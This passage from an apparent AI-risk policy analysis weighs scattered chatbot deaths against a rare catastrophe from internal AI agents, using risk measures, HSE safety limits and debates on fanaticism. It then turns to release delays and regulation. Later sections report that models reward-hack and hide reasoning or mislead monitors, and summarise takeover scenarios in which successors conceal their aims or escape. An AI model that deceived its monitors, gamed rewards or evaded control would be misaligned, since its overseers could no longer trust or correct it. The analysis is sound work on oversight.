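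Value-at-risk can also understate the danger when several companies run similar systems. Suppose two companies each have a 0.06% yearly chance of causing a disaster that kills 10 million. Each company's value-at-risk over the worst 0.1% of years is zero. The chance that at least one of them causes a disaster is about 0.12%, so their joint value-at-risk is 10 million. A regulator who used value-at-risk to examine the companies one at a time would find no risk. Expected shortfall avoids this problem. It is 6 million deaths for each company and about 10 million for both together, and Acerbi and Tasche proved that the combined figure can never exceed the sum of the individual ones.

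The Basel Committee (2016), which sets international standards for banks, adopted expected shortfall after the financial crisis of 2007–08 exposed weaknesses in its rules. The current rules, published by the Bank for International Settlements, require banks to average over the worst 2.5% of cases. At that level, B's expected shortfall is 20,000 deaths, which makes B look 20 times as bad as A. Averaging over the worst 0.1% makes B look 500 times as bad, and no fact about AI determines which percentage is right.

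When a disaster is rarer than the chosen tail, expected shortfall equals expected harm divided by the size of the tail. Averaging over the worst 0.1% of years therefore multiplies B's expected harm by 1,000 and leaves A's unchanged, which lowers the break-even probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 million.

Banks have good reason to accept such a large multiplier. They can cover ordinary losses from income, but one huge loss can bankrupt them, so they need to know how much capital would get them through a terrible year. Deaths are different because no reserve can offset them. Expected shortfall is more useful to a government for judging whether hospitals and food supplies would survive a disaster than for estimating how many lives a safeguard would save.

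### Limits on large accidents

Safety regulators often limit how frequently an accident of a given size may happen. Engineers draw these limits as a line on a chart of frequency against deaths. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, described the risk of a single accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year.

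HSE gives no figure for 10 million deaths. The simplest extension requires an accident with ten times as many deaths to be ten times as rare. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major chemical sites and since withdrawn, assumed this kind of relationship. Under that rule, an accident that kills 10 million people may happen no more than once in a billion years, so B's disaster is 50,000 times too frequent.

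That result deserves caution. HSE derived the 50-death criterion from the risks that ministers had judged just tolerable around the industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. HSE says the criterion applies directly only to major industrial sites and may not be valid for a burst dam or a crowd crush in a stadium. Ten million deaths is also 200,000 times the 50 deaths for which the criterion was written.

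The proportional limit also gives no extra weight to large accidents, although it may seem to. Fifty deaths once in 5,000 years and 10 million deaths once in a billion years both come to 0.01 expected deaths a year. B breaks the limit because the limit is strict, while A is exempt only because its victims die separately. If the same allowance of 0.01 deaths a year applied to A, its expected deaths would be 100,000 times the allowance, twice the ratio for B.

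A steeper line would give extra weight to large accidents. If an accident with ten times the deaths had to be a hundred times as rare, one that killed 10 million people would be tolerable only once in 200 trillion years, and no company could show that it met that standard. HSE's withdrawn guidance reported that recent research had questioned such extra weight, and told inspectors to rely on expected deaths. However, HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes a principle that judgements about the cost of safety measures should reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go". A regulator can accept both by letting expected deaths guide most decisions and requiring more spending where a single accident could kill many people.

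### Small risks to many people

HSE also sets limits on the risk to one person. It treats a yearly risk of death below one in a million as "broadly acceptable", meaning regulators would not usually demand further action. A's 1,000 deaths a year among 1.2 billion users work out to a risk of about 0.8 in a million for each user, just below that limit. B's risk is far below it. A regulator who looked only at the average person's risk would let both pass.

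HSE notes that a low average risk can still add up to a total that society will not accept. It also considers how unevenly a risk is spread, and gives gas as an example. Between 1994 and 1999, fires, explosions and carbon monoxide from gas killed about one person in 1.5 million each year in Great Britain, which is also below the boundary. HSE still took firm enforcement action because some landlords skipped simple safety checks and put their tenants, often young people, at much greater risk.

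A's deaths might be concentrated in the same way. If they all fell on 10 million of the 1.2 billion users, each would face a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, which is HSE's upper limit for risks imposed on the public. If they all fell on the 1.8 million or so who may show signs of suicidal planning in a given week, the risk would be about 1 in 1,800. Whether A is "broadly acceptable" therefore depends on which group the analyst averages over.

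In the 1980s, the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose used Down's syndrome to explain how small individual risks can produce a large total. Mothers under 30 each had about a 0.7 in 1,000 chance of having an affected baby, but they had so many babies that they accounted for about half of all cases. Mothers aged 40 and over faced a risk roughly 20 to 50 times as high but accounted for 13% of cases, so a programme for them alone would have missed most cases.

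Rose concluded from this that a measure which greatly benefits a population may offer little to each person who takes part, which he called the prevention paradox. A change to the chatbot that prevented a tenth of A's deaths would save 100 lives a year but lower each user's yearly risk by only 1 in 12 million. Users would not switch chatbots for that, so competition between companies would not bring the change about. The paradox applies equally to B, since removing B entirely would lower the average person's yearly risk by only about 1 in 17 million. The small individual benefit is therefore no reason to neglect either source.

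Cambridge Public Health's *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine* suggests that policy here may involve a conflict between two independent concerns, protecting the vulnerable and doing as much good as possible, which sometimes call for different measures. Reviewing Rose's work after 20 years, Doyle, Furey and Flowers (2006) concluded in *Sick individuals and sick populations* that public health needs both measures aimed at individuals and measures aimed at everyone. For a chatbot, these might mean recognising users in crisis and changing how it replies to everybody.

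### Reasons to give the tail extra weight

Ten million deaths in one disaster would do damage that the same number of scattered deaths would not. Hospitals would be overwhelmed, supply chains might fail, and some governments might fall. If these effects doubled the total harm, B's expected harm would equal A's. These effects are a good reason to raise the estimate of B's severity, and expected harm can include them without giving the tail special weight.

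HSE also demands stricter measures as uncertainty grows if the consequences could be irreversible or could affect future generations. Its more fundamental objection to balancing costs against benefits is that this places no upper limit on risk. HSE believes that society regards some hazards as unacceptable because their consequences are too extreme, "however small the likelihood". Unlike the argument about knock-on effects, this objection challenges expected harm as a measure. But HSE also reports the counterargument that fixed limits on risk can lead regulators to base decisions on worst cases that bear little resemblance to reality.

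People can also learn from repeated failures but may get no second attempt after a catastrophe. Suppose the company studies A's deaths and cuts the toll by 20% each year, while B's probability stays the same. Over ten years, A kills about 4,500 people, compared with an expected 5,000 from B, so B now ranks worse on expected harm alone.

This argument is weaker in practice, because people can only learn from failures they notice. If ChatGPT raised the suicide rate among its users by 1%, it would cause about as many deaths as A, and no existing study could detect them. B's disaster has no precedent, but smaller incidents may provide warning, as the attack on Hugging Face did for agents that act without authorisation. The argument is strongest for a disaster that would come without warning.

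**Future generations.** The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) that human extinction would destroy all the lives that could have followed. If a billion people at a time could live on Earth for another billion years, there would be about 10<sup>16</sup> future lives of ordinary length. Suppose one in a thousand of B's disasters ended in extinction. The yearly chance of extinction would then be 1 in 20 million, and the expected loss would be 500 million lives a year. Counted this way, A's 1,000 deaths would be equivalent to a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 10 trillion.

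The result depends on whether people who never come into existence lose anything. Many philosophers think they do not, although extinction might still be bad for other reasons. If only people alive now count, the loss from extinction would be about 8 billion lives, and a yearly risk of 1 in 8 million would match A.

The choice also depends on whether a life in the far future counts for as much as one today. In 2001 HSE discounted future benefits by 6% a year and raised the value of safety by 4% a year, a net discount of about 2%. At that rate, Bostrom's 10 million billion future lives count for as much as about 500 million lives today. HSE said that its conventions might need re-examination over very long periods, and many philosophers reject any discount based only on when someone lives. Whether to discount future lives is an ethical choice that changes the answer by a factor of about 20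 million, far more than any plausible improvement in the evidence about AI would.

**Fat tails.** In a 2009 analysis of climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman showed that extreme outcomes can dominate an analysis even when they are very unlikely. This result is known as the dismal theorem.

1. Nobody knows exactly how variable future outcomes are, and everyone has to estimate this from a limited record. Allowing for that ignorance makes the tail of the distribution "fat", meaning that the probability of ever more extreme outcomes falls slowly.
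2. Under a standard assumption in economics, losing a little more does greater harm the poorer people already are, and this harm grows without limit as their consumption approaches zero.
3. The harm grows faster than the probability falls, so adding up harm times probability gives no finite answer. In theory, people should give up almost anything now to secure a little extra consumption in the future.

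An analyst can restore a finite answer by capping the worst possible loss, but the answer then depends heavily on the cap. William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many real uncertainties do not meet.

Deaths cannot exceed the world's population, so the expected toll is finite, but it still depends heavily on the shape of the tail. B's disaster kills exactly 10 million people, but a real one might kill more. Suppose that the yearly chance of at least 10 million deaths is 1 in 20,000, and that this chance falls tenfold each time the toll rises tenfold. B's expected harm, counting disasters up to the death of everyone, then rises from 500 to about 3,800 deaths a year. About 40% of this comes from disasters that kill more than a billion people, whose combined probability is only 1 in 2 million a year. If the chance instead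 falls a hundredfold each time the toll rises tenfold, B's expected harm is about 1,000 deaths a year, the same as A's. The ranking by expected harm therefore depends on how quickly the probability falls for death tolls on which nobody has any data.

### Tiny probabilities and fanaticism

If the stakes are large enough, tiny probabilities can dominate a calculation of expected harm. Someone might claim that a routine software update has a one in a trillion chance of causing extinction. By Bostrom's figure for future lives, that is an expected loss of 10,000 lives, ten times A's yearly toll. Nobody could disprove the claim, and anyone could make a similar one about almost any action, including canceling the update.

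Philosophers call the view that a tiny chance of a sufficiently enormous benefit is better than a modest benefit for certain "fanaticism". Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) argues for it starting from trades that seem reasonable. A 99% chance of saving a million people is better than saving 1,000 for certain, and a 98% chance of saving a billion is better still. A long chain of such trades, each with a slightly lower chance and a much greater benefit, ends with a tiny chance of an astronomical benefit. If every step is an improvement, the last gamble must be better than saving the 1,000.

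Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to hold either that at some point no increase in the benefit, however large, can make up for a slight fall in its probability, or that a series of improvements may not be an improvement overall. Wilkinson also argues that some ways of avoiding fanaticism make the right choice depend on how well life went for distant or long-dead people whom the choice cannot affect.

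Bradley Monton argued instead, in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), that people should treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero, an idea that goes back to the 18th-century mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli. His reason was that a person has only one life, and someone who always pursues tiny chances of huge rewards will almost certainly end up with nothing.

The difficulty for Monton's view is where to set the threshold. The Comte de Buffon, an 18th-century naturalist, proposed 1 in 10,000, which would exclude B from the analysis. Monton leaves the threshold partly to the individual, and his own is many orders of magnitude lower, so he would count B in full. Whether a risk falls below any threshold also depends on how the analyst divides it up. B's chance is 1 in 20,000 over one year but about 1 in 2,000 over ten, and ten companies with similar agents would together reach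 1 in 2,000 in one year. A regulator that applied Buffon's threshold to each company and each year separately could ignore a combined risk that exceeds it.

Taking B's 1 in 20,000 chance seriously is ordinary prudence. In 1999 a person in the United Kingdom had about a 1 in 16,800 chance of dying in a road accident, according to HSE, and British law required drivers to wear seat belts. B's probability is too large to raise Monton's worry about fanaticism, which becomes a problem when a case rests on a chance as small as one in a trillion.

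HSE's rules on precaution offer a practical way to separate the two. HSE applies the precautionary principle when there is good reason to believe that serious harm might occur, even if the likelihood is remote, and when uncertainty prevents a normal assessment. Good reason means either that the activity resembles others known to be dangerous or that a sound theory, peer reviewed where necessary, explains how the harm could happen. The risk that internal agents corrupt their successors meets this test better than the software update does, because researchers have described the steps and seen agents act without authorisation. The test does not produce a probability, but it excludes invented numbers.

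### Estimates that nobody can check

Even when a scenario is well founded, experience may be unable to correct the estimate of its probability. Suppose B's true chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000 a year, which would make its expected harm ten times A's. Twenty years without a disaster would still be 98% likely, compared with 99.9% if the chance were 1 in 20,000. Two decades of safe operation would therefore barely help distinguish the two probabilities.

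This lets people choose the number that suits them, since a company can defend a low estimate for years without being proved wrong, and a campaigner can do the same with a high one. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical risk scores can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, particularly when people use them to compare different fields or allocate resources. The harm from A is also hard to measure, but larger trials and better records could narrow the range of estimates.

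However, refusing to act on estimates that cannot be checked would be no safer, because no new kind of disaster has a record before it happens. HSE's procedures do not treat a lack of evidence of risk as evidence that there is no risk, although HSE accepts that repeatedly finding nothing in a thorough search may be informative. The sensible response is to show how the ranking changes across the range of plausible probabilities and to distrust any conclusion that holds at only one of them.

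Critics of tail measures also worry about the people who die in the meantime. If a government removed B and left A alone for 50 years, about 50,000 people would die from A, and there is a 99.75% chance that removing B would have prevented nothing. A's victims would be identifiable people, some of whose families would go to court, while B's victims are hypothetical unless the disaster happens.

Nobody knows in advance which of A's users will die next year, so until then A's victims are as anonymous as B's. People's tendency to give more to help an identified person than an anonymous one is therefore no reason to prioritize A's victims. If known victims had priority, the company would owe more to families after a death than it owed to users before it, which would discourage prevention. The better argument for prioritizing A's victims is that their deaths are nearly certain and known measures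 might prevent some of them, but expected harm already gives those deaths full weight.

### Consent and fairness

A's users chose the chatbot, benefit from it and can stop using it. Most of the people B could kill have never dealt with the company, will benefit later, if at all, and cannot opt out. Many people think it is worse to impose a risk on someone than to offer it.

HSE's limits reflect a similar judgement. HSE suggests that a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 is the most that any large group of workers should bear for much of their working lives. Its limit for risks imposed on the public for society's benefit is ten times stricter, at 1 in 10,000. If an analyst borrowed that ratio and counted each bystander's death as ten times as bad as a user's, B's weighted harm would be 5,000 a year and B would rank first, as it would with any ratio above two. This is only an analogy, because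 HSE uses the ratio to set limits on risk, not to weigh deaths.

Users' consent is only partial, though. Nobody knows a user's yearly risk of death from using a chatbot, so users can't be told it. Some users are children. People who are losing touch with reality are among the most likely to be harmed, and they can't properly weigh the risk of a conversation that may make their condition worse. Consent therefore justifies only a modest discount on A's deaths, and perhaps none for the most vulnerable users.

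The distinction is also less clear in real deployments than in A and B. Public chatbots harm people who never chose to use them, including fraud victims and women depicted in fake sexual images. A terrorist who used a public model to make a pathogen would also kill bystanders. The analyst should therefore check whether the victims of each harm accepted the risk, rather than assume that victims of public deployment did and victims of internal deployment did not.

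### Probabilities or measures

A and B rank differently under the two measures only if B's probability falls within a certain range. A scores 1,000 on both measures in this table.

| Yearly chance of B's disaster | Expected deaths a year | Expected shortfall, worst 0.1% of years | Ranked worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 million | B on both |
| 1 in 20,000 | 500 | 500,000 | A on expected deaths, B on shortfall |
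| 1 in 1 million | 10 | 10,000 | A on expected deaths, B on shortfall |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.01 | 10 | A on both |

B is worse on both expected harm and tail risk if the chance is above 1 in 10,000, and A is worse on both if it is below 1 in 10 million. So a person who puts the chance at 1 in 1,000 and a person who puts it at 1 in a billion will disagree about which is worse, whichever measure they both use.

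Much of the real dispute seems to be about how likely extinction is, though the people involved may describe it as a disagreement about whether to focus on catastrophes. The median superforecaster's estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 works out at about 1 in 20,000 a year. That is the same probability as B's, but with 8 billion deaths instead of 10 million, so the expected toll from AI as a whole is 400,000 deaths a year. Anyone who accepts the forecast and thinks that a substantial part of the risk comes from internal deployment can rank internal use as more dangerous without giving any extra weight to the tail. Someone who thinks the true probability is a thousand times lower gets 400 deaths a year, fewer than A causes.

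Uncertainty about B's probability can also change the comparison. Suppose an analyst is 90% confident in the sceptics' view that B's chance is 1 in a million a year, but gives a 10% chance to its being 1 in 1,000. The average, weighted by confidence, is about 1 in 10,000, which is the break-even probability, so the analyst should regard B as no better than A despite mostly agreeing with the sceptics. To rank A as clearly worse, a sceptic has to be confident that the alarming estimates are wrong, not just think they probably are. Averaging also rewards exaggeration, because a very high estimate can raise the average even if few people believe it. Analysts therefore have reason to ask for the argument behind an estimate before including it.

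A smaller part of the dispute does concern the measure, and an analyst can express it as a single number, the weight of a death in a catastrophe relative to a death that happens separately. Expected harm gives a weight of 1. Expected shortfall gives 40 at the percentage banks use and 1,000 over the worst 0.1% of years. Safety regulation suggests a lower weight than expected shortfall does. HSE's limits differ by a factor of ten between workers and the public, and its withdrawn guidance for chemical sites mentions a suggested maximum of ten for the ratio of a safety measure's cost to its benefit before a company can refuse it as grossly disproportionate.

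A sound approach is to start from expected harm, include knock-on effects and irreversible losses in the estimate of severity, and state openly any extra weight given to the tail. A weight between one and ten seems defensible as an allowance for imposed risk and the lack of a second chance. Nobody has given a comparable argument for a weight of 1,000, which comes from a measure designed to keep banks solvent. A weight of ten lowers the break-even probability for B from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. At a probability of 1 in 20,000, B ranks worse than A with any weight above two.

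Ziosi and colleagues find little research on which risk measures suit frontier AI, and no agreed way to combine several risks into a total for a company. International risk standards do not require a single number, so an analyst can report expected harm and expected shortfall side by side, with the break-even probability and the weight at which the ranking changes. Disagreement about the weight changes the break-even probability by a factor of about ten. Two analysts' estimates of the probability itself can differ by a factor of 1,000 even when their estimates for each step in the reasoning are close. Better evidence about the steps would therefore usually do more to settle the ranking than more debate about the measure.

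## Using the comparison to decide on release, safeguards and law

When a company or government decides where to put its next safety team, it is more useful to know how much harm an extra measure would prevent than which deployment does more harm, because the larger harm may be harder to reduce. How much a measure would prevent depends on how many of the easy fixes people have already made and on who else could act.

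### Where the next safety team should go

The hypothetical chatbot causes 1,000 deaths a year, and the internal agents have a 1 in 20,000 yearly chance of killing 10 million people, or 500 expected deaths a year. Suppose hundreds of people already work on the chatbot's safety, so each new team would prevent about 1% of its deaths. Hardly anyone works on the agents' safety, so the first team there would reduce the chance of disaster by a tenth, and each further team would reduce it by half as much as the one before.

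| New team | Expected deaths prevented a year if it works on the chatbot | Expected deaths prevented a year if it works on the agents |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 50 |
| Second | 10 | 25 |
| Third | 10 | 12.5 |
| Fourth | 10 | 6.25 |

The first three teams should work on the agents and the fourth on the chatbot, even though the chatbot's expected death toll is twice as high. Sending the first three teams to the chatbot would prevent 30 expected deaths a year instead of 87.5.

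The break-even yearly chance of disaster also changes, to 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the figure for the totals. At that probability, a first team working on the agents does as much good as a team working on the chatbot. Someone who puts the chance at 1 in a million would still assign every team to the chatbot.

The risks of public deployment are sometimes easier to reduce than those of internal deployment. For example, restricting Grok earlier would have prevented many of its sexualised images, and an extra team working on internal agents could not have prevented as much harm in the same few days.

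Doctors, parents, banks, police and courts can all reduce harm from a public chatbot, and its users can stop using it. Almost nobody outside the company can reduce the risk from its internal agents unless a law or an agreement gives outsiders access. An hour of a regulator's time may therefore do more good if spent on internal use.

Companies' policies suggest that internal risk gets less attention than public risk. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the safety policies of twelve developers. All twelve describe safeguards for deployed models, but only eight set conditions for halting development. This is weak evidence, because policies show what companies intend, not what they spend. Even if internal risk is neglected, that is only a reason to look for inexpensive measures, since some problems are neglected because nobody knows how to make progress on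 them.

### How a change to one deployment affects the other

The example treats the chatbot and the agents as separate, but a decision about one usually affects the other. Better protection of a model's weights reduces the risk from both, as does training that makes the model less likely to deceive people. Holding back a release can reduce public harm but increase internal risk.

Suppose a new chatbot model would cause 150 more deaths a year than the model it replaces. Delaying its release by four months would prevent 50 deaths. But the company would keep using the model internally during the delay, and outsiders would have less time to learn what it can do and prepare. If the delay raises the agents' yearly chance of causing a disaster by more than a tenth, from 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 18,000, it causes more expected deaths than it prevents. If the new model is safer for users than the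 old one, the delay increases both the deaths from public use and the risk from internal use.

### The case against delaying release alone

The most developed argument that delays can backfire is *Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 blog post on AI Futures Notes. It comes from the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development. The writer is mainly worried about a takeover by a misaligned AI, or by an AI that serves a few people, and reasons roughly as follows.

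1. A company uses an AI internally to do AI research, and that AI builds a more capable successor.
2. The company releases the successor. If the successor is able and inclined to take over, it does so then. If not, the company puts it to work on research and the cycle repeats.
3. The successor's goals depend on the goals of the AI that built it.
4. Once a successor is strong enough to take over, people are unlikely to keep it from the public. It may hide its aims during tests or outmanoeuvre the people who want to hold it back. Competitors may push the company to release something so useful, and the AI may escape or a thief may steal it.
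5. The best time to intervene is therefore before the company hands its research to AI, and delaying release does nothing about that step.

In *AI 2027*, an AI called Agent-4 fully automates research in late 2027 and builds a misaligned successor, Agent-5. Company and government leaders soon defer to Agent-5. The writer says that intervening in 2030 would be far too late, even if a descendant of Agent-5 killed no one until then.

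The writer thinks delay also has downsides. It widens the capability gap, which concentrates power and leaves society less time to understand new abilities. It also withholds tools that could help people coordinate or do safety research. The writer tentatively concludes that nobody should delay public deployment without also slowing development and internal deployment. In a footnote, the writer goes further and prefers that companies release models nearly able to automate AI research *before* using them for research internally.

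One counterargument in the post is that a released model may help someone carry out a biological attack or cyberattack. The writer thinks delay reduces this risk in the near term, has unclear effects over one to five years, and is probably harmful after that, because defenders learn from gradual releases. Another is that rivals can use a released model to speed up their own research or collect its answers to train their models, which the writer calls plausibly the biggest downside of release. Finally, delaying release might be a political step towards slowing internal use, which could make the delay worthwhile even if its direct effect is bad.

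The conclusion depends mostly on the third step, which is much the same as an assumption in the earlier chain of probabilities. That assumption is most plausible once AI does nearly all the research, because people then choose little of the training data or method. Anthropic says Claude leads about a quarter of its research and development, so people still have many chances to stop one model from passing a bad goal to the next.

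The second step matters less than it seems. A reader commented under the post that takeover by an internal model seemed much more likely than takeover by a public one. If so, the case for slowing internal use is stronger, and delaying release looks even less relevant to the main danger.

The harm from a capability gap depends on whether outsiders lack knowledge of what the internal models can do or the use of those models. Disclosure can supply the knowledge without a release. In November, METR told the public how fast Anthropic's research was advancing, partly on the basis of models nobody outside the company could buy. But a hospital that wants to find flaws in its software before attackers do needs to use a capable model. Giving a model only to selected partners probably doesn't provide most of the benefits of release, though for cybersecurity it could provide a large share if the partners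 maintain widely used software.

The post's writer judged the risk of catastrophe from misuse of models at the level of Claude Mythos to be quite low, and would have released Mythos soon after its training. Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have both raised their assessments of how much their models could help an attacker. Anthropic's accusations against Alibaba and other Chinese companies, if true, also support the worry about rivals. Both developments weaken the case for quick release but not the case for slowing internal use.

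The writer also doesn't weigh the ordinary harms of public use, such as fraud or loneliness. Someone who thinks AI takeover is very unlikely will care more about these harms, and will want to know whether the new model is better or worse for users than the old one.

The argument therefore shows that delaying a release has drawbacks, and that a delay doesn't address the most dangerous step if internal research continues unchanged. It doesn't show that every delay is harmful. Holding a model back for three weeks to repair a faulty filter prevents misuse with little downside. The writer's warning applies much more to holding a model back for many months while thousands of copies help to build its successor.

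### Keeping the most capable models inside

In November 2026 some people in the industry discussed doing the opposite of what the post recommends. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on 24 November, many employees no longer believed that their companies could safely release their strongest models. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Mills about a discussion over whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Others wanted to stop training new ones.

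Outsiders would still get some of the benefit. The companies could build business, scientific and mathematical products on their best models without releasing the models' full abilities, as Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* explains in its account of the article.

This plan makes sense if the danger comes from users. A model that could help a terrorist make a pathogen is safer if only vetted employees can use it, although it remains worth stealing. But Mills reports that the employees worried largely about control. Her sources said that models were learning to cheat for rewards during training, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version for the monitors. Keeping a model that deceives its monitors inside the company does not make it more honest, and it may have wider permissions there.

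If the sources are right, the reassuring view METR took of the monitors in the spring may no longer hold, because it relied on the models' reasoning being readable. But the sources are anonymous, and Axios does not report how often models hide their reasoning.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use. This matches Anthropic's August assessment, in which it rated internal use as more likely than external use to lead to catastrophe through known misalignment. The position is also inconvenient for Anthropic, which relies heavily on its internal agents.

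Keeping a model inside the company would also create the large capability gap that a small group would need to seize power. If a company concludes that it cannot control a model, it is safer to restrict what the model does internally or to stop using it. AI Futures Notes adds that a model too dangerous to deploy anywhere may also be too dangerous to train, because someone could steal it or it could persuade people to deploy it.

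### Slowing internal use

Six days after the Axios article, Anthropic's chief executive proposed limits on the internal step itself. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out principles for legislation on companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises them:

- Companies would assess a model's risks when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as before release, and would publish serious incidents.
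- Government bodies or approved third parties would test and audit models, and the authorities could stop training or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk to society.
- Independent evaluators would have access close to that of employees.
- A company would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and the regulator could extend the wait.
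- Models at set levels of capability would have to meet matching standards of safety and security.

The waiting period addresses the step that worries the AI Futures writer. As reported, it does not prevent a company from releasing a model during the wait if the model passes its assessments. The public would then have the model for two or three months before the model began work on its successor, much as the AI Futures footnote recommends.

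The 90-day wait would slow research by less than 90 days per generation, because the company could keep using the older model for research in the meantime. If research stopped completely during each wait, a company that needs six months for each generation would need nine, and would train four generations in three years instead of six.

Anthropic is already trying a shorter version. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at improving the next generation. If the model passes checks for internal use, staff may use it for safety and security work during those days. Anthropic may also extend its delay in training the next model, now due to start in January, if its safeguards are not ready. Before it deployed an early Mythos model widely among its staff, it had allowed only 24 hours for tests of this kind, according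 to Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, has proposed a limit that would apply whether or not a model is released. He wants developers to agree on thresholds, based partly on perplexity, that none will cross until they have better ways to monitor their models, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. He also wants experts to look for flaws in a model's safety case before anyone uses the model.

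David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the large companies they govern. He said that large laboratories could absorb the costs but makers of small custom models could not, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article. Amodei's plan covers only companies at or near the frontier, which weakens this objection, but the objection still applies to a start-up trying to reach the frontier.

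Others want stronger measures than the plan offers. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls it a step in the right direction but would pause AI research as soon as possible. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he would seek an international agreement. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that even the standard Anthropic hopes others will copy remains badly inadequate. Lifland's point matters for comparing public and internal deployment because a national limit on internal use does not restrict laboratories in other countries.

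### What existing rules count as a catastrophe

Existing laws and company policies reflect a judgment about which harms matter, although they seldom present it as a choice of risk measure.

| Rule | Harm it is meant to prevent | Persuasion | Psychological harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident | Not named | Not named |
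| New York's RAISE Act | Closely follows California's final wording | Not named | Not named |
| EU Code of Practice | "Systemic risk", with no fixed number of victims | Named, as harmful manipulation | Only as a possible further risk, to public mental health |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Not tracked since 2025 | Not tracked |

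California's definition also requires that the harm arise from a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. New York's legislature originally passed RAISE with a threshold of 100 people. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* reports that a bill Anthropic has proposed starts at 50 deaths or $1 billion.

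These thresholds resemble the tail measures, because a death counts only if dozens of others happen in the same incident. The hypothetical chatbot kills 20 times as many people each year as California's threshold requires, but one at a time, so none of its deaths would count. The American fraud losses linked to AI in 2025 would not count either, because they came from thousands of separate complaints, and even the recorded total is below $1 billion. Neither law specifies how likely a catastrophe must be before a company has to act. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework with their own thresholds.

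OpenAI's threshold is at least 20 times California's in the number of people harmed and more than 100 times in financial damage. A single attack that killed 300 people would be a catastrophe under California's law but would not meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

The EU's approach comes closest to counting exposure. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk mentions a model's reach and includes serious effects on public health and on society as a whole. The Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show they comply with the Act, requires every signatory to assess four risks: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. A signatory that thought its chatbot was worsening mental health across a population would have grounds to treat that as a systemic risk, but the company would make that judgement first.

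METR's comparison of twelve companies' policies shows the same pattern. As of December 2025, Google DeepMind's and NVIDIA's policies covered manipulation or persuasion, OpenAI's and Anthropic's did not, and none listed psychological harm to users. OpenAI does measure distress among its users and test how its models reply to it, but it does so outside the framework whose thresholds can lead it to hold back a model.

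A narrow definition is defensible if other laws cover the remaining harms. Families and state attorneys general are already suing over suicides, fraud is a crime whatever tool the criminal uses, and California has a separate law on companion chatbots. But it would be a mistake to read the frontier laws as a ranking of all AI harms, because a company could comply fully with SB 53 while its chatbot caused more deaths than any incident the law describes.

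### Rules that begin at release and rules that reach inside

| Rule | What release triggers | What reaches internal use |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A public report on the model, including risk assessments | Review before "extensive" internal use, confidential quarterly risk summaries, incident reports within 15 days |
| RAISE, from January 2027 | A similar public report | Similar duties, plus registration of developers and incident reports within 72 hours |
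| EU AI Act and Code | A detailed report on the model | A general safety framework, serious-incident reports, and probably other duties when a company uses its own system |
| Proposed federal AI Risk Evaluation Act | A ban on release without compliance | A duty to hand over code and weights on request, with no penalty tied to internal use |
| OpenAI's framework | Safeguards before release at the "High" level | Security during development at "High", and full safeguards during development at "Critical" |

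OpenAI's own policy is the clearest about when safeguards are required. A model that reaches "Critical" needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. But OpenAI can change the policy, and no outsider can enforce it.

The laws also cover internal deployment, but less firmly than public release. Kwon and Casper point out that neither SB 53 nor RAISE defines "extensive" internal use. A company could start with a few test users and give the model more tools each week until hundreds of teams relied on it, with no clear date on which the duty began. Their example is a model that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day through February. By March it may be considerably more capable, but if the company judged each change to be minor, none would require disclosure before the quarterly report, which gives the regulator a summary without the test data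 behind it.

The EU AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use. Kwon and Casper argue that most internal use would fall under it, but nobody has yet tested that reading. For a model that never reaches the market, regulators would mainly see the company's general framework and would not receive the detailed report on what the model can do.

Under the federal proposal, regulators could demand a company's code and weights, but they would first have to know which company to ask. A firm that used a powerful system only internally might break the law for years before anyone noticed. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site. Registration under RAISE helps regulators identify developers, but not the systems they run.

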